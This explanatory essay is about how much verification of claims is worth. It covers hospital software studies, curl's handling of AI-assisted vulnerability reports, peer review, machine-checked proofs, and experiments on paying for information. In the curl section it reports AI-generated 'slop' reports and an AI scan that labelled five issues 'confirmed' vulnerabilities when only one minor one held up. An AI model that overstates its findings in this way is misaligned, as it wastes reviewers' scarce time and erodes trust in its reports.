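A hospital that buys such software rarely knows how well it will work on its own patients. It can test the software on a sample of them, but the study costs money. Researchers normally choose a sample large enough to give precise estimates, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue against this because a precise estimate is useful only if it leads to a better decision. For now, the hospital should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that benefit is, and consider the uncertainty when deciding whether to pay for a study.

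Suppose the hospital thinks that either 1 or 3 per cent of its patients have a low ejection fraction, and considers both equally likely. The software is free and has an average net benefit of 3.9 cases per 1,000 patients, so the hospital would use it. But if the true share is 1 per cent, using the software leads to a net loss of 3.4 cases per 1,000. Knowing the true share would prevent that loss half the time, which is worth 1.7 cases per 1,000 patients, or about $31 per patient.

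A study that scanned 200 patients would cost $360,000. If it found two cases or fewer, the hospital should drop the software. A sample this small would sometimes lead to the wrong decision, which reduces the study's value to about $15 for each patient the hospital expects to use the software on. For 50,000 patients, the study is worth $755,000, so the hospital should run it. For 5,000, even perfect information would be worth only $156,000, less than the study costs.

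In practice, a hospital is uncertain about the software's error rates as well as the share of patients with the condition. Sadatsafavi and colleagues handle this by simulation. They start from a small pilot sample and generate many sets of possible true values that fit it. For each set, the computer simulates the results of the planned study, adds them to the pilot data and picks the option that then looks best. It scores that choice by its net benefit under the values that produced the results. The value of the study is the average score minus the net benefit the hospital could expect without the study. If there is no pilot sample, an expert can give an estimate and say how many patients' worth of evidence it deserves. For example, an estimate of 30 per cent that she trusts as much as a sample of ten patients counts as three cases in ten.

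*Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) applies the same method at an earlier stage. At that point, a team has built a risk model and must decide whether to go on to validation or collect more data, which can bring the model's predictions closer to patients' true risks.

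## Reviewing a flood of AI-written bug reports, papers and proofs

Unlike a hospital, which chooses how many scans to order, a software project can't control how many claims strangers send it to check. Anyone can now have an AI system write a detailed bug report, research paper or mathematical proof with little effort. Checking it still takes an expert's time, and the experts who receive these claims have no more hours than before.

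### Security reports sent to curl

The program curl transfers data over the internet and is installed in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can tell the project about a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The project's security team, which had seven members in 2025, then reviews the report to verify the claim that the flaw is real and affects security.

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, has published figures on bug reports to the project for years. The project began paying a bounty for valid reports in April 2019 and received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. The team confirmed 73 of them (15 per cent) as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs, while nearly all the rest were neither.

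In 2025, the share of submissions confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5 per cent. About a fifth of submissions in the first half of the year were what Stenberg calls AI slop, text that someone had plainly generated with AI and not checked. Other reports also got worse, and he suspected that AI had misled the people who wrote them.

Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Some of these people have only about three hours a week for curl. The team can dismiss a crude false report in minutes, but a long, well-written one can take hours to refute, so AI raised *c* while it lowered *p*. *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), one of Stenberg's weekly emails, mentions that twelve reports arrived in a week through HackerOne, the website that handled them, and that none was valid.

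The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, after spending a little over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to invent flaws. Submissions fell at first, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, though some slop still arrived.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that slop stopped being a problem in March and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15 or 16 per cent. Almost every report now showed signs of AI help, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May, the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

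Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were largely responsible. The bounty doesn't fully explain the earlier slop either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports without a comparable rise in slop.

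### What share of reports must be valid

As with the heart tests, only the lower end of the verification band matters, because the team has to understand a flaw before it can repair it. A review is worth its cost when *p* is above *c*/*V*.

Suppose a review takes 3.5 hours of the team's time at $100 an hour, so *c* is $350, and finding a vulnerability is worth $5,000 to curl's users after the cost of repairing it. The $100 and $5,000 figures are invented. While the bounty lasted, a sponsor paid an average of about $1,220 for each valid report, which reduces *V* to $3,780.

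| Period | Share of reports that were valid | Break-even share | Average gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024, with bounty | 15% | 9.3% | $217 |
| 2025, with bounty | Below 5% | 9.3% | A loss of at least $161 |
| From March 2026, no bounty | About 15.5% | 7.0% | $425 |

A team that still assumed the old rate of 15 per cent in 2025 would have reviewed every report and lost at least $161 on each. In spring 2026, a team still assuming 2025's rate of 5 per cent would have ignored every report, giving up an average gain of $425 on each. At one report a day, it would have left about one real vulnerability a week unrepaired.

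Without a bounty, raising the share from 5 to 15.5 per cent changes the decision only if *V* is between about $2,300 and $7,000. At either share, the team should read everything if *V* is above that range and nothing if *V* is below it. *V* is an average that is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on rare, serious flaws. Only 3 of the first 73 vulnerabilities were rated "high", the second-highest severity, and none received the highest rating. According to Stenberg (2026), the October 2026 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one rated high, the third with that rating since 2021.

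A team that reads its reports can notice when *p* has changed, though not immediately. If reports are independent, twelve invalid ones in a row are 3.8 times as likely when 5 per cent are valid as when 15 per cent are. Evidence that *p* has risen accumulates more slowly. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counts seven new reports in a week, one of them valid, which favours 15 per cent over 5 by only about 1.5 to 1. Six such weeks in a row would raise that to about 13 to 1, but a team that had stopped reading its reports would not have this evidence.

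It also needs a separate *p* for each source. In October 2025, when fewer than one in twenty outside reports described a real vulnerability, the team finished working through 809 possible issues found by two AI scanning tools. About 15 per cent were real problems, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That share includes ordinary bugs, so it isn't directly comparable with the rate for outside reports, but the team made about 120 repairs from the tools' findings at a time when AI-written reports had a terrible reputation.

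The table assumes that an hour of a reviewer's time is always worth $100. At 3.5 hours each, more than seven reports a week take at least 25 hours, before anyone writes a fix or a public notice. Stenberg wrote in May that reports took up almost all his days and that his wife had become worried about his hours. If the work he and his colleagues gave up was worth more than about $220 an hour, even the better reports of 2026 were no longer worth reviewing on average.

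### When writing gets cheaper and reading doesn't

Kuhle, whose model supplied the two limits of the verification band, also uses it to explain why an hour of checking becomes more expensive when papers flood in. An author's reputation in the model is the probability that her papers are correct. She gains something from every paper she writes, such as a longer publication list, and more if people use it. Each further paper takes more effort than the last, so she stops when the next would take more effort than it is worth to her. If writing takes half the effort and readers treat her papers as before, she writes twice as many.

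Readers have a fixed number of hours between them. If there are few papers, they can check them all, but once there are too many, checking one means leaving another unchecked. Each hour spent on one paper then gives up the value it would have had on another, and *c* is that value multiplied by the hours a check takes. The value of an hour rises until the number of papers still worth checking equals the number that readers have time for.

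The verification band then narrows, as it did for the weld when the fee rose. The table shows by how much, using the values Kuhle chose for his graphs. He assumes that a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, that reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that an author gains as much from writing a paper as from having people use it. In the first row, readers can only just check everything.

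| Cost of writing | Papers written | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | All | 100% |
| One half | 1.9 times as many | 0.35 to 0.82 | 52% |
| One tenth | 9 times as many | 0.61 to 0.70 | 11% |
| One hundredth | 89 times as many | 0.66 to 0.67 | 1% |

Readers check the same number of papers in every row. When writing a paper takes a tenth of the effort it once did, they ignore an author who is right 60 per cent of the time, although they would have checked her work before. They also accept the work of an author who is right 70 per cent of the time without checking it, even though 30 per cent of her papers are wrong. As the effort of writing falls towards zero, the range of reputations at which readers check papers shrinks to the break-even reputation, two thirds in this example, and readers choose which papers to use by reputation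 alone.

AI can also reverse this. The band depends only on the readers' total hours multiplied by the cost of writing and divided by the time a check takes. If the readers' hours are fixed, the band widens only when checking time falls by a larger proportion than the cost of writing. If both fall to a tenth, the band stays the same. Starting from the second row, if the cost of writing halves again and checking time falls to a quarter, readers can once more check everything.

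The model assumes each author's reputation is known and fixed, which doesn't fit curl well. Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, and the share of valid reports changed threefold within a few months. Kuhle cites some support for the prediction about established authors. In one experiment, 23 per cent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate author, compared with 65 per cent when it listed only his junior co-author. This shows that reputation influences referees, but it doesn't show that a flood of papers makes them rely on it more.

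Readers may respond by asking an AI system to summarise the papers instead. Kuhle imagines a summary that reports the majority answer in a large literature. In this example, careful authors are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, while papers that copy an AI system's answer all make the same error. When the AI is wrong, the majority answer is still correct as long as fewer than 37.5 per cent of papers are copies. If journals also let the AI referee submissions, and it accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. Relying on summaries to save attention therefore works only while enough people do independent work.

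### How curl rationed its attention

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, rather than start ignoring unknown reporters. The team feared a surge of reports when it reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, reports only seven submissions in the first week, one of them valid. No emergency had come up during the pause, and no worried company had bought a support contract to get through the month.

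Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but he acknowledged in August that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. The team received the report of the flaw rated high on 15 September, confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The same report in early July would have waited a month.

Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Only reports that look high or critical in severity stay private. Stenberg says the team could quickly rate more than 90 per cent of recent submissions below "high". This rule sorts reports by *V* instead of by reputation, so a newcomer with a serious finding still gets the team's full attention, but attackers learn about minor flaws sooner.

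The team considered dismissing the least serious vulnerabilities. But if it refuses to list a real one in the public catalogue of security flaws, the reporter can appeal, and another body may list it anyway. Yet each listing makes security staff around the world check and update their copies of curl. For a flaw that could hardly ever occur in practice, that work may outweigh the benefit, so even a true report can have a negative *V*. Stenberg now intends to decline more of these reports.

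### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the expert

In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system, some with machine-checked proofs. Publication doesn't establish that the other results are correct, so a reader should use a different *p* for each group.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A long proof or a persuasive style doesn't make it more likely to miss an error. If it accepts a complete proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms. The remaining risk is a fault in the checker or an extra axiom that the author added.

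An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be formally correct but mean something different from the sentence in the abstract. A theorem about all objects with certain properties is true but useless if no object has those properties. The checker also can't determine whether a result is new or interesting.

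Suppose a mathematician would save 200 hours by building on a correct result and waste 300 by building on a wrong one. Reading the full proof would take her 80 hours, while comparing a formal statement and its definitions with the claim would take 4 hours. If the result has only an ordinary proof, she should read it when *p*, the probability that the result is correct, is between 0.40 and 0.73. If it has a formal proof, she should check the statement when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.99.

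At *p* = 0.8, she would therefore trust an ordinary proof without reading it, for an expected gain of 100 hours. If the proof were formal, she would check the statement, and the expected gain would rise to 156 hours. At *p* = 0.3, she would ignore an ordinary proof but still check the statement of a formal one. So formal proof helps unknown authors, who would be ignored by Kuhle's readers, and also exposes errors by the established authors those readers would trust.

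On these invented figures, one person working full time would take about 30 years to read 722 ordinary proofs, and a year and a half to check 722 formal statements. The time per statement varies with the definitions it depends on. A claim about whole numbers may need only a few familiar ones, while a claim in a specialised field may rest on hundreds of new ones, and an error in any of them could change the statement's meaning.

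### Asking people about only part of a paper

Most research papers have no formal proof to check. In *When Should Humans Step In*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tried to save reviewers' time by asking them to judge only some aspects of each paper. They divided a review into ten aspects, including novelty, clarity and soundness. A language model scored all ten, a selection rule chose which ones a human should score, and a statistical model then predicted the paper's final review score.

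They tested this on about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Predictions using 20 to 30 per cent of the human information, or two or three aspects out of ten, were about as good as predictions using all of it, and much better than predictions from the language model's scores alone.

The value of asking a human to judge an aspect depends on how much that aspect counts towards the final score and how uncertain the human's judgement remains once the AI's scores are known. In the simplest case, where the remaining uncertainties are unrelated, the value is the aspect's squared weight times its remaining variance. If soundness has a weight of 3 and a variance of 1, and clarity has a weight of 1 and a variance of 4, asking about soundness is worth 9 and asking about clarity is worth 4. The human should therefore judge soundness, even though the AI is less reliable on clarity.

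The method may save less time than the reduction in scores suggests, because a reviewer who judges only soundness still has to read the methods and results, and may need nearly as long as for a full review. The method also treats human judgements as the truth. Kuhle cites evidence that referees agree with one another only modestly, so a system that predicts their scores well could still miss the errors they miss. A conference could use the method to decide which questions to ask its reviewers, but someone about to rely on a result in a clinic would need a different check.

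### Making the claimant pay

A reporter spends a few minutes sending curl a false claim, and the team may spend several hours checking it. One remedy is to require a deposit and return it if the report is valid. When curl still paid an average of $1,220 per valid report, a deposit of about $125 would have deterred anyone who knew their report's chance of being valid was below 9.3 per cent, the break-even point.

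Many reporters don't know their chances. Stenberg thinks a lot of them sincerely believe they are helping. Someone who wrongly thinks he has an even chance would expect to gain about $550 despite the deposit, and would stop only after losing it a few times. Without a bounty, the same deposit would make an honest researcher with a real even chance lose $62 on average for offering free help. Stenberg also objects that international payments and refunds create work, and that a fee would keep out some people with valid reports. He preferred to drop the bounty, a change that needed no payment system.

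Reputation takes less work to administer, and it is informative. Five people earned 44 of curl's first 69 bounties, so the team has good reason to read their reports first. But the other 25 went to 22 different people, and a rule that admitted only proven reporters would have excluded most of them. Penalties are even weaker, because a user whose HackerOne score drops after a bad report can open a new account. Stenberg described other attempts in a talk summarised by LWN, a free software news site. When he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming worked to some degree but didn't stop the flood.

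Demanding evidence is more promising, because good evidence is easier to produce for a true claim than for a false one. Stenberg asks reporters for a reproducer (a small program that makes the flaw appear), a proposed repair, and an opening paragraph in their own words. If they leave out the reproducer, the team has to write it.

Suppose that 90 per cent of valid reports and 10 per cent of invalid ones come with a working reproducer.

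| Share of all reports that are valid | *p* with a reproducer | *p* without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (2025) | 32% | 0.6% |
| 15.5% (2026) | 62% | 2.0% |

With a break-even share of 7 per cent, the team should read the reports that have a reproducer and set aside the others, whichever year's figure it uses for *p*. Requiring a reproducer therefore protects the team against an outdated *p*, but loses one valid report in ten.

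A reproducer becomes weaker evidence that a report is valid as AI systems learn to write reproducers for harmless behaviour. If 60 per cent of invalid reports had one, a 2025 report with a reproducer would have only a 7.3 per cent chance of being valid, barely enough to justify reading it. Stenberg already complains of reports that combine curl's options in ways nobody would use. In May 2026, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours, the team had reduced them to one minor vulnerability and one ordinary bug. The other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. A reproducer can show how a program behaves, but someone who knows what the program is for has to decide whether that behaviour is a security problem.

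Filtering proposed code changes takes curl less human effort, because about 200 automated jobs have to succeed before a person spends any time on a change. In January 2026, Stenberg said that AI-written changes hadn't been a problem for the project.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) proposes something similar for research papers. Authors would publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer can check one link at a time. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide a long Lean proof into short pieces. The author draws the diagram once; without it, every reader has to reconstruct the argument. If the diagram took ten hours to draw and saved each person who checked the paper two hours, the time saved would equal the time spent after five people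 had checked it.

Ma has built a prototype and accepts that good diagrams will take expert judgement and differ between fields. An AI system could presumably fill in a plausible diagram for a worthless paper. Lean would reject a false step in a proof, but no program can yet check in the same way whether an experiment supports a conclusion. A journal that adopted blueprints would still need reviewers to check some of the links, starting with those the main claim depends on.

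## Experiments on what people pay for information

Emergency doctors, school principals and curl's security team rarely know exactly what a check is worth, so it is hard to prove that they check too much or too little. In an experiment, the researcher can set the probabilities and payoffs, calculate the value of the information, and compare it with what people offer to pay.

In several of the experiments below, each participant states the highest price she would pay for information. A computer then draws a random price, and she buys the information at that price if it is no higher than the one she stated. Her stated price determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by stating what the information is worth to her. If she states $3 for information worth $1 to her, she may have to buy it for $2.

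### Paying for a warning

In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested 207 people, mostly students, at the University of Arkansas. Each participant started with $25 and lost $20 if a random draw produced a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. They knew the chance of a black ball, which was 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent.

In the terms used for the weld, the claim is that the ball is white. *V* is the $5 a participant saves by not buying protection, and *D* is $15, the $20 loss minus the $5 price of protection. The break-even probability is 0.75, so a participant who wants the highest average winnings should buy protection when the chance of a black ball is above 25 per cent.

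Participants could also pay for a hint about the ball's colour from a "gremlin" chosen at random from a group. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black", which gave false alarms, and some always said "white", which missed black balls. Participants saw how many of each type were in the group, so they could work out both error rates. They practised with free hints, then named a price of up to $5 for each of six hints. One of their 24 decisions, chosen at random, determined their pay, which averaged $25.50 for 45 minutes.

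The table applies the benchmark formula from the paper, which assumes that participants care only about their average winnings.

| Chance of a black ball | Default action | Value of a perfect hint | Value if half of white balls cause a false alarm | Value if the hint misses half of black balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No protection | $1.50 | $0 | $0.75 |
| 20% | No protection | $3.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
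| 30% | Protection | $3.50 | $1.75 | $1.25 |
| 50% | Protection | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0 |

The chance of a black ball determines which kind of error does more damage. When black balls are rare, the participant goes unprotected by default and wastes $5 on protection after each false alarm. When they are common, she buys protection by default, and a miss leads her to give up protection she needed.

The average offer was close to the benchmark, but individual offers were often far from it. Only 22 per cent were within 50 cents of the hint's value. A quarter were at least $1 too high, and another quarter were at least 83 cents too low. When the chance of a black ball was 10 or 20 per cent, participants overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints whose only errors were false alarms.

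Average offers also rose steadily with the chance of a black ball, from $0.86 at 10 per cent to $2.10 at 50 per cent, although the hints are worth most at 30 per cent. The same instinct would lead the maintenance manager to spend most on inspecting the welds she trusts least, even though inspections are worth most for welds near her break-even point.

Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many participants didn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Offers fell by about the same amount for either kind, whatever the chance of a black ball. When asked to explain their choices, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. Some participants reacted to errors that couldn't have occurred. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always say "black", the answer "white" must be true, but 28 per cent of participants bought protection after hearing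 it, compared with 5 per cent when every gremlin was honest.

This mistake could lead the maintenance manager to buy the wrong test. Suppose a strict test fails every faulty weld but also 30 per cent of sound ones, while a lenient test passes every sound weld but also 30 per cent of faulty ones. At her original *p* of 0.95, the strict test is worth $3,300 and the lenient one $6,300. After her colleague's "can't tell" lowers *p* to 0.826, the strict test is worth about $11,600 and the lenient one $7,100. If she treats all errors alike, the tests will look equally useful to her in both cases.

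She may find the comparison easier with counts. Out of 1,000 welds at the original *p*, the strict test would catch all 50 faulty ones but lead her to replace 285 sound ones. The lenient test would catch 35 of the faulty welds and lead her to replace no sound ones. Ugarov and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals made better decisions when they received test results as expected counts instead of conditional probabilities.

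### Too much for weak checks, too little for good ones

In *Does the Size of the Signal Space Matter?* (Je and Jeong, 2025), 130 Americans recruited online guessed whether a ball drawn from a hidden box would be red or blue. A correct guess earned 100 points, worth $1. Before guessing, they could pay to learn which box the computer had chosen. If one box was 60 per cent red and the other 60 per cent blue, knowing the box raised their chance of guessing correctly from 50 to 60 per cent, so the information was worth 10 points. The table shows the results for pairs of boxes.

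| Share of the main colour in each box | Value of knowing the box | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 24.8 points |
| 80% | 30 points | 24.1 points |
| 90% | 40 points | 37.8 points |
| 100% | 50 points | 38.0 points |

Across all eight versions of the game, an extra point of value raised the average offer by only a quarter of a point. On the fitted line, people overpaid for information worth less than about 30 points and underpaid for information worth more. The average would look the same whether every participant was a quarter as sensitive to value as she should have been, or a quarter of them priced the information perfectly and the rest ignored its value.

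Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, also found in a laboratory experiment that people undervalue improvements in accuracy. They attribute this mainly to how people revise their beliefs. If strong evidence should move someone from 50 to 90 per cent, but she expects it to move her only to 65, she will see little reason to pay extra for it.

Their participants also disproportionately preferred information that might make them certain. A manager with this preference might choose the $14,000 strip-down, which is never wrong, even though the ultrasonic test would leave her about $7,000 better off on average. Ugarov and colleagues looked for the same preference and didn't find it, so it may depend on the task.

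Professionals judging familiar material made similar mistakes. In *How is Information (Under-) Valued?* (Hoffman, 2011), people who worked in internet business guessed the prices of real domain names and the quality of real websites. They could then pay for information to improve their guesses. More than 80 per cent systematically underpaid for highly accurate information.

The published version, *How Is Information Valued?* (Hoffman, 2016), reports that the experts also overpaid for information of little value, which suggests they were not simply reluctant to pay for help. Like the online participants, they responded too weakly to differences in quality.

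Many of the experts were also overconfident. If an expert guesses correctly 70 per cent of the time, learning the right answer is worth 30 per cent of the prize, but she will pay no more than 10 per cent if she thinks she is right 90 per cent of the time. Hoffman found that overconfident experts bought less information, but the overpayment and underpayment remained after he adjusted for overconfidence.

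In real decisions about verification, overconfidence would usually lead to too few checks, because a reviewer who is too sure of her own verdict sees little to gain from another check. Insensitivity to quality would lead to the wrong mix of checks. A manager who pays roughly the same for any second opinion, whatever its quality, will ask too many colleagues to look at photographs and order too few ultrasonic tests.

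### Information that cannot change the decision

People also pay for checks that can't change what they do. In 295 of the 1,242 offers in the Arkansas experiment, or 24 per cent, participants were willing to pay for a hint that couldn't affect whether they bought protection.

People may pay for information that won't change their decision because they want to feel surer of a choice they have already made. Eliaz and Schotter proposed this motive in *Paying For Confidence* (2010). If someone must choose between two actions and already knows which is more likely to be right, learning whether its chance is 60 or 80 per cent won't change her choice. Participants in their experiment paid for such information anyway.

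La Nauze and Myers (2023), in *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?*, gave a representative sample of 1,902 American adults a budget for light bulbs and a choice between 12 LED bulbs and 24 halogen bulbs. Participants said which package they preferred at a series of prices. They then said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to read information about the bulbs' running costs and lifespans. Those who read the information chose between the packages again.

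The information was useful only to people who changed their choice. For example, someone who switched to LEDs and then valued them at $6 more than the price difference gained $6. Reading also takes effort, so the economists separately measured how much participants wanted to be paid to read similar information about obsolete bulbs.

If people judged the information correctly, those who offered a dollar more for it should have gained a dollar more on average, after allowing for effort. The correlation between offers and gains was only 0.04. Luck affects each person's gain, so even perfect judgement wouldn't produce a perfect correlation. But luck should average out across many people, and average gains still didn't rise in line with offers.

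Offers also had no clear connection to how uncertain people were about the running costs or how strongly they preferred one package. People who were unsure of the costs and had only a slight preference should have offered more, because they were the most likely to change their minds.

La Nauze and Myers found that people sometimes undervalued information and sometimes overvalued it. They calculated that the best subsidy for reading the information would be about $9, compared with a price of $20 for the package of LEDs. That is how much, on average, people undervalued the information if the subsidy was just enough to persuade them to read it. By the same reasoning, an employer might do better to pay reviewers for the time they spend checking than to rely on them to see the benefit, though the experiment didn't test this.

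People did better in the jar game designed by Aycinena and colleagues, where it was easier to see whether more evidence could matter. The researchers tested 156 students in Guatemala and the United States. A correct guess of the jar's colour earned 1,000 experimental dollars and a wrong guess earned 300. About 40 to 46 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar. Each student got four free balls and could buy up to five more, at a price drawn between 0 and 100 for each ball. Students saw all, half or none of the free balls before deciding how many to buy.

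A small purchase that is worthless alone can be useful if free evidence will follow, as the section on imperfect tests explained. Suppose a student has seen three red balls and one blue, and no free balls are still to come. She should buy only if a ball costs about 6 experimental dollars or less, and should then buy all five. If she has instead seen two red balls and two free ones are still to come, a single purchased ball is worth about 15.50 experimental dollars.

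As this reasoning predicts, the prospect of free balls led students to buy more when the balls they had seen favoured one colour and fewer when the colours were tied. In a tie, any single ball could decide the guess, so a free ball could replace a bought one. The students could work out a ball's effect by counting colours, whereas a shopper can't tell from a box of light bulbs whether she is likely to change her mind. This suggests that people fail to ask whether information could change their decision mainly when the task doesn't prompt them to, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

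### Curiosity and avoidance

*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports five online experiments, with 2,361 participants, on when people want information they can't use. Some participants could learn the answer to a riddle, and others could learn how well they had done on a test. Both groups were more eager to know when the question felt more important or when they had faced it more recently. In one of the test-score experiments, people were also more eager to see their results when they expected good news.

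People may also be more curious when there are more possible answers. In another part of Je and Jeong's study, 179 people played versions of the box game with two, three, four or five boxes. Learning which box the computer had chosen was always worth 20 points, but the average offer rose from 23.6 points with two boxes to 29.8 with five. Je and Jeong suggest that people pay to resolve uncertainty for its own sake, and that more boxes leave more to find out. A separate group of 158 people, who received the information free, didn't value the game more when it had more boxes.

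At work, curiosity could lead people to verify a striking new claim before a duller one that matters more. They could also avoid checks that might bring bad news. Golman and colleagues describe an employee who doesn't read her manager's evaluation because she expects criticism, even though she might learn something useful from it.

Some people accept feedback but choose a form that lets them explain away bad news. In *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2021), participants chose how they would receive feedback about their intelligence. They tended to choose feedback that made a poor result easy to misread in their own favour, and on average they remained overconfident afterwards. An executive who has publicly backed an AI system may be tempted to choose a vague review of its work over a test it could clearly fail. An organisation can reduce this risk by letting someone else choose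 the check.

### When paying more is reasonable

A participant may pay more than the benchmark because she dislikes risk, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Economists often model moderate risk aversion with logarithmic utility, under which losing half her money hurts a person as much as doubling it would please her. Suppose a participant in the Arkansas experiment has this attitude to the $30 she holds, including $5 for turning up. When the chance of a black ball is 10 per cent, she should pay up to about $2.57 for a perfect hint, rather than the benchmark of $1.50, because the hint lets her avoid a large loss without buying protection every time.

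Risk aversion has the opposite effect when the default is already safe. If the chance of a black ball is 50 per cent, the same person would buy protection without a hint. The hint could save her $5 but can't make her safer, so she should pay at most $2.38 for it, slightly less than the benchmark of $2.50. Similarly, a manager who intends to replace a doubtful weld can't use the danger of a leak to justify paying extra for an inspection.

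To allow for this, Ugarov and colleagues estimated each participant's attitude to risk from her decisions without a hint. These attitudes explained some of the deviations but not the main pattern. A risk-averse person should give more weight to misses, relative to false alarms, than in the benchmark. But when black balls were common, participants gave misses too little weight.

Paying for information out of curiosity or for peace of mind is also reasonable if the person who enjoys the knowledge pays, but it is harder to defend when someone else does. Ugarov and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 per cent of Americans said they would prefer a free full-body CT scan to $1,000 in cash, although doctors don't recommend such scans for healthy people. Someone who gives up $1,000 for reassurance may be satisfied, but if the scan leads to further tests, her insurer may have to pay for them, and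 she bears the medical risks.

Participants also had little reason to calculate carefully. If prices between $0 and $5 are equally likely, offering $1 too much costs a participant only 10 cents on average, because the mistake matters only when the price falls between what the information is worth to her and what she offered. Only one of her 24 decisions counted towards her pay, so the expected loss was less than half a cent. People might take more care over a $3,000 inspection. But carelessness alone would scatter the offers at random, and it doesn't explain why participants bought protection after a "white" that had to be true.

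### From the laboratory to AI claims

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had found AI output unreliable or irrelevant to their local circumstances, 91.5 per cent said they verified it, compared with 80.8 per cent of other users. People who reported more kinds of difficulty with AI tended to consult more sources, but the correlation was weak (0.15).

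Checking more after finding errors makes sense if the output is still worth using when it passes. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, and did not record how much time or money a check took or whether the output was wrong. The 80.8 per cent could reflect sensible caution, wasted effort or a wish to appear careful.

The Arkansas experiment is a better guide to how people might respond to a stated error rate. The AI reviewers in Lijo's study often wrote out the cost comparison and then checked everything or nothing. The Arkansas participants also had all the numbers they needed, but the amounts they offered for hints only loosely matched what the hints were worth. If employees behave the same way, telling them how often an AI system is wrong won't be enough to make them check the right amount. They may need a rule that links the error rate to an action, such as "inspect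 this type of weld if at least one in sixty is faulty".

The laboratory tasks also did not test the effect of blame. Participants risked only their own winnings, while a maintenance manager may have to explain a leak to her employer. Suppose *p* is 0.995, so an inspection that costs $3,000 is worth only $900 to the company. If she dreads being blamed for a leak as much as losing another $500,000, the inspection is worth $3,400 to her, and she will order it at the company's expense. If an inspection might expose an earlier mistake of hers, she could instead become too reluctant to order one. These effects are inferred from the calculation, and their size would depend on how her employer treats a manager who skipped an inspection for good reasons and was unlucky.

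## Checking many claims from the same AI system

So far, we have valued an inspection by its effect on one decision about one weld. If the same AI system will judge a hundred more welds, inspecting this one also gives the manager evidence about the others, so she undervalues the inspection if she considers only the claim about this weld.

### What it is worth to know the error rate

The manager's *p* of 0.95 means that she expects 5 per cent of the welds the system approves to be faulty. Suppose this is an average of two possibilities. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system's error rate is 2 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is 17 per cent because the system performs badly on old tanks. The system will approve another hundred welds, and no inspector will be free to check them, so she will have to decide whether to trust or replace each one based only on the system's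 approval.

If the error rate is *q*, trusting a weld gains her (1 − *q*) × $20,000 − *q* × $180,000 on average. That is a gain of $16,000 at 2 per cent and a loss of $14,000 at 17 per cent. Without knowing the rate, she trusts every weld, for an average gain of $10,000 per weld. She would still trust them if she learned that the rate was 2 per cent, but at 17 per cent she would replace them and avoid an average loss of $14,000 on each. Knowing the rate is therefore worth 0.2 × $14,000 = $2,800 per weld, or $280,000 for the hundred.

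Even one inspection provides some of this. There is a 5 per cent chance that the inspector finds the first weld faulty. If so, the probability of the higher error rate rises from 20 to 68 per cent, and the manager should expect 12.2 per cent of later approvals to be wrong. This is above her break-even rate of 10 per cent, so she replaces the hundred welds and saves an average of $4,400 on each. Before the inspection, this possible saving is worth 0.05 × $4,400 × 100 = $22,000, on top of the $9,000 for the first weld itself. The $14,000 strip-down is therefore worth buying when the decision on a hundred other welds depends on the result, although it costs too much for one weld alone.

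A larger audit provides more evidence about the AI system. In the table, the manager audits similar welds on tanks the company is about to scrap, so the results matter only as evidence about the system.

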